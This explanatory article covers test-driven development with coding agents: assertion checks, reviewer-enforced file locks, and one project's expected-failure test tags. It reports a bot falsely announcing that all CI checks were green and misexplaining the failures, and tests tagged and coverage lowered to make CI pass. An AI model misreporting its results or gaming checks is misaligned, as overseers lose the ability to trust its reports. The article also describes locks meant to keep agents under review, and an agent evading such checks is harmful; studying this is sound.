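Checks that read one function at a time often have this limitation. boa-restrictor's *Require at least one assertion per test (PBR010)*, another Python lint rule, doesn't follow calls and would report that `test_marked` has no assertion. *Rule Coverage Gaps*, the documentation for a JavaScript test linter, lists custom assertion functions among the things the linter doesn't interpret. Agents edit helper code fairly often. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, 15.1% of 11,640 test edits changed helpers or fixtures (shared set-up code for tests).

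The simplest remedy is to put helpers in the test directory and have both checks cover all of it. Mutation testing can also reveal the weaker assertion, because it measures what the tests detect, wherever the assertion is. tianpan.co (2026) recommends running it on changed code in CI and requiring new tests to detect the mutations. After a correct repair, the original helper would catch a mutation that charges one person an extra cent, but the `>=` version would not.

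### Holding the code until a person has read the test

A reviewer can notice that 180 is the wrong total for the tip test, which none of these programs can determine from the test alone. An instruction to stop and wait for the reviewer depends on the agent's compliance, but a file lock can enforce the wait:

1. With `bill.py` locked, the agent writes `test_tip`, runs it and shows the failure.
2. The reviewer reads the test, any helpers it calls and the failure report.
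3. If the test is right, the reviewer unlocks `bill.py` and locks the test and its helpers.
4. The agent writes the option and runs the suite again.

The agent must not be able to change the lock, so the hook's script and settings also need protection, including from shell commands. *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* includes an optional approval step just before its program applies a patch, which achieves the same thing without locks.

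Some enforcement tools make it harder for an agent to pause for a reviewer. In tdd-cli, no step type ends with a failing test, and an optional hook prevents the agent from stopping during a run. To pause, the agent has to report a blocker, which releases the hook.

A rule that every commit needs passing tests causes similar trouble, because it would reject a separate commit for `test_tip`. *Claude Code* (2025), a practitioner's article, describes trying such a rule to stop the agent from committing broken code, finding that it wasn't enough, and eventually denying the agent direct access to `git commit`. A person or a separate program can then commit the failing test.

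The review can fail if the reviewer approves the test without reading it closely. Research on code generation with user feedback offers little evidence of how often that happens. Liang and colleagues describe one such project that included a study with real users, but its larger evaluations used a simulated user whose answers came from a correct implementation. That simulated user would always reject the 180, which a hurried person might approve.

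## One project's tags for tests that should fail

CleverAgents, an automation platform written in Python, keeps tests of unfixed bugs in its main suite and tags them as expected failures. People develop it alongside many coding agents, which write tests, repair code, review pull requests and sort issues. Records from March to June 2026 in its public repository at CleverThis show how the tags worked in practice. The records cover a single project, and nobody compiled them as a study.

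The project uses two test frameworks. Behave runs scenarios, which are tests written in almost ordinary English, and Robot Framework runs the integration and end-to-end tests.

### Three tags and an inverted result

CleverThis' *Contributing*, the project's rules for contributors, requires a test for each bug before anyone repairs it. If the missing cent were bug 12, its test might look like this:

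```gherkin
@tdd_issue @tdd_issue_12 @tdd_expected_fail
Scenario: Splitting a bill keeps every cent
  Given a bill of 100 cents for 3 people
  When the bill is split
  Then the shares add up to 100
```

`@tdd_issue` marks a test written for an issue, and a tag such as `@tdd_issue_12` identifies the issue by number. `@tdd_expected_fail` marks a test that is expected to fail. In Robot Framework, the same tags have no `@`.

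One contributor merges the tagged test into the main branch. Someone else, if possible, then fixes the bug in a separate pull request that also removes `@tdd_expected_fail`, and a CI check confirms the removal. The two issue tags stay permanently so anyone can trace the test to its bug.

After each test with an expected-failure tag runs, the project's code inverts the result, so the suite counts a failure as a pass and a pass as a failure. When a tagged test unexpectedly passes, the suite also prints a message that begins "Bug appears to be fixed". This works like pytest's strict marker, except that pytest lists expected failures separately. CleverAgents counts them as ordinary passes, so a test it reports as passed may have had a failed assertion.

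The inversion requires all three tags, according to a post in CleverThis's pull request 4175. The person or agent who wrote the post had corrected 45 tags in the end-to-end tests that had a colon in place of an underscore, and had added the missing general tag. The corrected tags still began with `@`, which is wrong for Robot Framework, so the next commit removed it.

The repository has tests for the inversion. Brent Edwards, a contributor, pointed to them in pull request 1185, CleverThis' *fix(test): remove lingering @tdd_expected_fail tags for closed bugs #797 and #1028* (2026). One checks that a tagged test that fails is reported as a pass, and another checks that a tagged test that passes is reported as a failure. They can't show whether a particular test deserves its tag or fails for the right reason. While pull request 4175 was open, spacing errors in 16 end-to-end test files kept Robot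 Framework from recognising their settings. If a tagged test had failed because of such an error, the suite would have counted it as passed.

### What the project told its agents

On 7 April 2026, a commit added the tags to the instructions of several agents, including those that write tests, repair bugs, review pull requests and answer developers' questions. According to the commit message, the purpose was to prevent confusion when agents encounter tests with inverted results. The message doesn't describe a particular mistake or include a count of mistakes.

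The instructions for the agent that repairs failing tests are in CleverThis' *CleverAgents Test Fixer* (2026). Before the agent decides between a deliberate change of behaviour and a bug, it must check the test's tags:

| Tags | What the test did | Reported result | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | failed | passed | leave the test and its tags alone |
| all three | passed | failed | check whether the issue is closed; if so, delete only `@tdd_expected_fail` |
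| issue tags only | passed | passed | nothing |
| issue tags only | failed | failed | treat it as an ordinary failure |

The second row shows why the agent needs this check. Suppose somebody has fixed the bug that lost a cent but left the expected-failure tag in place. The agent sees a failing test, checks the specification and finds that a bill should add up. By the general rule, a valid test that fails means a bug in the code, so the agent would start changing a correct function.

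However, the rule doesn't cover what the agent should do if the test now passes but the issue is still open, and the project soon had such cases.

### Tagging tests until CI passed

Work on CleverThis's pull request 4175 had begun by 6 April, when CI was failing on the main branch. The plan was to tag the failing tests so that CI could pass. *Contributing* describes the tag for new tests that demonstrate a bug, but applying it to existing tests isn't misuse in itself, because both uses keep a known failure visible and linked to an issue.

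The problem was deciding which tests to tag. The fourth commit covered nine feature files whose tests had issue tags but no expected-failure tag. By the project's convention, this means that the bug is fixed and the test should run normally. But a post in the thread treated the missing tag as an omission, and the commit added it to 40 scenarios.

A later post, signed by the project's bot, said that the plan was complete and all CI checks were green. The next post reported three failing CI jobs. In two of them, 40 Robot tests had failed with the message that their bugs appeared to be fixed. The bot said the tags had been "mistakenly left in place" after the repairs. This explanation was wrong for some tests, because earlier posts list two of the same Robot files as newly tagged in this pull request. A review in pull request 1185 had also found one of those two files without the tag on 2 April.

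The eighth commit removed these tags, but the eleventh again added expected-failure tags to tests because they had issue tags. In a post after 14 commits, the committer acknowledged not having realised that "Bug appears to be fixed" meant the test was passing, and having kept adjusting the tags' format instead. The lesson given in the next post was "only tag tests that actually fail".

These posts all appeared under a project owner's account, and only some are signed as automated. Several unsigned ones thank someone for "your insight" or tell a reader "You were absolutely right", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that an agent wrote them. The mistake is clear from the record, whoever made it.

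During the same work, the project lowered the required code coverage from 97% to 85% and then to 50%. The stated reason was that tests tagged as expected failures don't contribute to coverage. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because tagged tests still run. A test that fails early may execute less code, but it can still execute some. No measurement in the thread separates the effect of the tags from other causes. The project merged the pull request on 8 April, after 78 commits.

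### A tag for a fault the project had created

The lower coverage requirement soon caused a problem. One Robot test checks that the requirement is 97%, so it could not pass while the figure was lower, and it had an expected-failure tag citing issue 4305. When the project restored the 97% requirement, the test passed, the tag inverted that result to a failure, and CI failed on the main branch.

Rui Hu, a project member, fixed this in pull request 5264, CleverThis' *fix(ci): resolve lint errors and remove stale tdd_expected_fail tag* (2026), which removed all three tags from the test. Two different agents reviewed the change, both signing as the bot. The first called the removal "correct procedure". The second called it a critical error and asked Hu to restore the two issue tags.

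The second review was right about the written rule, which the first contradicted. The first came from the agent that talks to developers, one of the agents whose instructions the 7 April commit was supposed to update. The thread doesn't show which version of the instructions that agent was using.

Hu merged the change anyway on 9 April, explaining that the tagged "bug" was only a temporary configuration change and that issue 4305 was now closed. This was a reasoned exception, since the issue tags exist to connect a test with a real bug, and here there was none. The change removed only the link to the issue. The test still runs and would still fail if anyone changed the 97%, so the second review's warning of losing "permanent regression protection" overstates the loss.

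### The tags that seemed to remain

The dates explain an earlier disagreement in CleverThis's pull request 1185. The pull request was meant to remove expected-failure tags from tests of two closed bugs. Two comments objected that it had deleted only the documentation about the tags and that four tests still had them. Later reviews found that the tags were gone.

The objections in the comments were about an earlier version of the commit, which the author replaced on 2 April. Three reviews approved the new version, but all came from the author's own account, so the hosting platform wouldn't accept them as formal approvals. One of the three reviews is signed as automated. Edwards marked his own comment, about the tags' names and the tests of the inversion, as "not my LLM".

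An agent whose job was to tidy the issue tracker then closed the pull request as a duplicate of issue 1182, the issue it was meant to resolve. Somebody reopened the pull request within half an hour, and the project merged it that evening.

The CI results are a better reason to question this change. The four tests belong to the end-to-end suite, which passed with the tags in place and failed after their removal, as it would if the four tests were still failing. But the suite had also failed on the first version, and the last review attributed the new failure to an existing problem on the main branch. Nobody posted the names of the failing tests, so the thread doesn't show whether these four were among them.

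A post in pull request 4175 suggests that the tests did pass a few days later. It lists them among passing tests whose expected-failure tags had just been removed. So somebody had evidently tagged them again after 2 April, and the tags had to be removed a second time.

### From 234 skip tags to expected failures

By 10 April, the feature files contained 234 skip tags, and the test command excluded every scenario that had one. Hu replaced them in pull request 7221, CleverThis' *feat(tests): replace all @skip tags with proper @tdd_expected_fail tags or remove them* (2026), which changed 82 files. He merged it on 13 April. A comment above each skip tag listed the issue and expected-failure tags intended for the test, so most of the conversion was mechanical.

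Hu then ran the suite, and 84 scenarios tagged as expected failures passed, so the inversion reported them as failures. He removed those tags but kept the issue tags. The 84 aren't a share of the 234, because a tag at the top of a feature file applies to every scenario in it.

Some of the 84 scenarios had a short history and were not old tests that people had forgotten after fixing the bugs. The scenarios for checking TLS certificates, for example, were among those that received expected-failure tags in the eleventh commit of pull request 4175. By 10 April they had skip tags, and Hu then found that scenarios in their file passed. Some of the 84 may therefore never have failed, although someone may also have fixed the bugs in the intervening days.

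Other tests still failed even though their issues were closed. The pull request's description originally listed bugs 1080 and 3046 as open, and a review signed by the bot accepted this. A more thorough review, unsigned and posted under Hu's own account, found that both bugs, along with bug 2609, had been closed for days. The reviewer assumed that the fixes hadn't reached the main branch. Hu replied that they had, but that they addressed other aspects of the bugs, so the tags had to stay.

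Issue 4227 was also closed. Scenarios in three files passed, but one in a fourth file still failed, and Hu added a comment to explain why. Issues 4271 and 4281 were still open, although the scenarios that cited them passed. The agent's rule doesn't cover that case. Hu treated the result of each scenario as decisive and used the issue only to explain it, which is the better approach.

The issue numbers weren't always much help either. About 30 feature files cited issue 4178 alongside another issue, and the review under Hu's account called the relationship unclear. According to pull request 4175, somebody had opened 4178 days earlier for "Miscellaneous failing TDD tests". A later reader can't work out from an issue covering so many unrelated failures why a particular test should fail or when to remove its tag.

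Tags at the top of a file caused further work. One file had an expected-failure tag that applied to all of its scenarios, but some of them passed, so Hu had to move the passing ones to a new file. The new file combined tests for two bugs and had both issue numbers at the top, so a search for either bug would also find tests of the other. Hu then split that file, but a line of explanatory text in each of the resulting files happened to begin with `@tdd_expected_fail`. Behave parsed it as a misplaced tag, and the coverage run crashed.

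### Before and after the instructions

On 3 June, the HAL9000 account, which had posted the bot's reviews, committed another clean-up. According to the commit message in CleverThis' *CleverAgents Core* (2026), this commit removed outdated expected-failure tags from 22 scenarios in 11 files and kept the issue tags, as the rule requires.

All the bugs listed in the message have numbers above 4175, so the issues were opened after that pull request. At least two of the 11 files were tagged in the pull request's ninth commit. Their tags may have been there for about eight weeks, but the message doesn't include the dates of the repairs, so it doesn't show how long the tags were out of date.

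Comparing the agents' work before and after the commit of 7 April gives only weak evidence that the instructions helped. The wrong tags in pull request 4175 were first added before the commit, and the June clean-up followed the rule. But that was one correct clean-up, two months later, and an agent had approved the removal of all three tags on about 9 April, after the commit. There was also no comparison group of agents working without the instructions, and the project changed hundreds of tags in the same few weeks.

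The records also don't show how often agents came across tagged tests. If an agent understands `@tdd_expected_fail` and leaves the test alone, that correct decision doesn't appear in any pull request. The records therefore can't be used to calculate the rate of right or wrong decisions.

The instructions warn most strongly against "fixing" a tagged test because it was reported as passing, but none of these threads contains a clear case of an agent doing this. Most of the documented mistakes are expected-failure tags on tests that passed, either because somebody added the tag without checking or because nobody removed it after a repair. Because the tag inverts the result, both kinds of mistake showed up as failures as soon as the tests ran, but somebody still had to recognize that the problem was in the tag and not the code.
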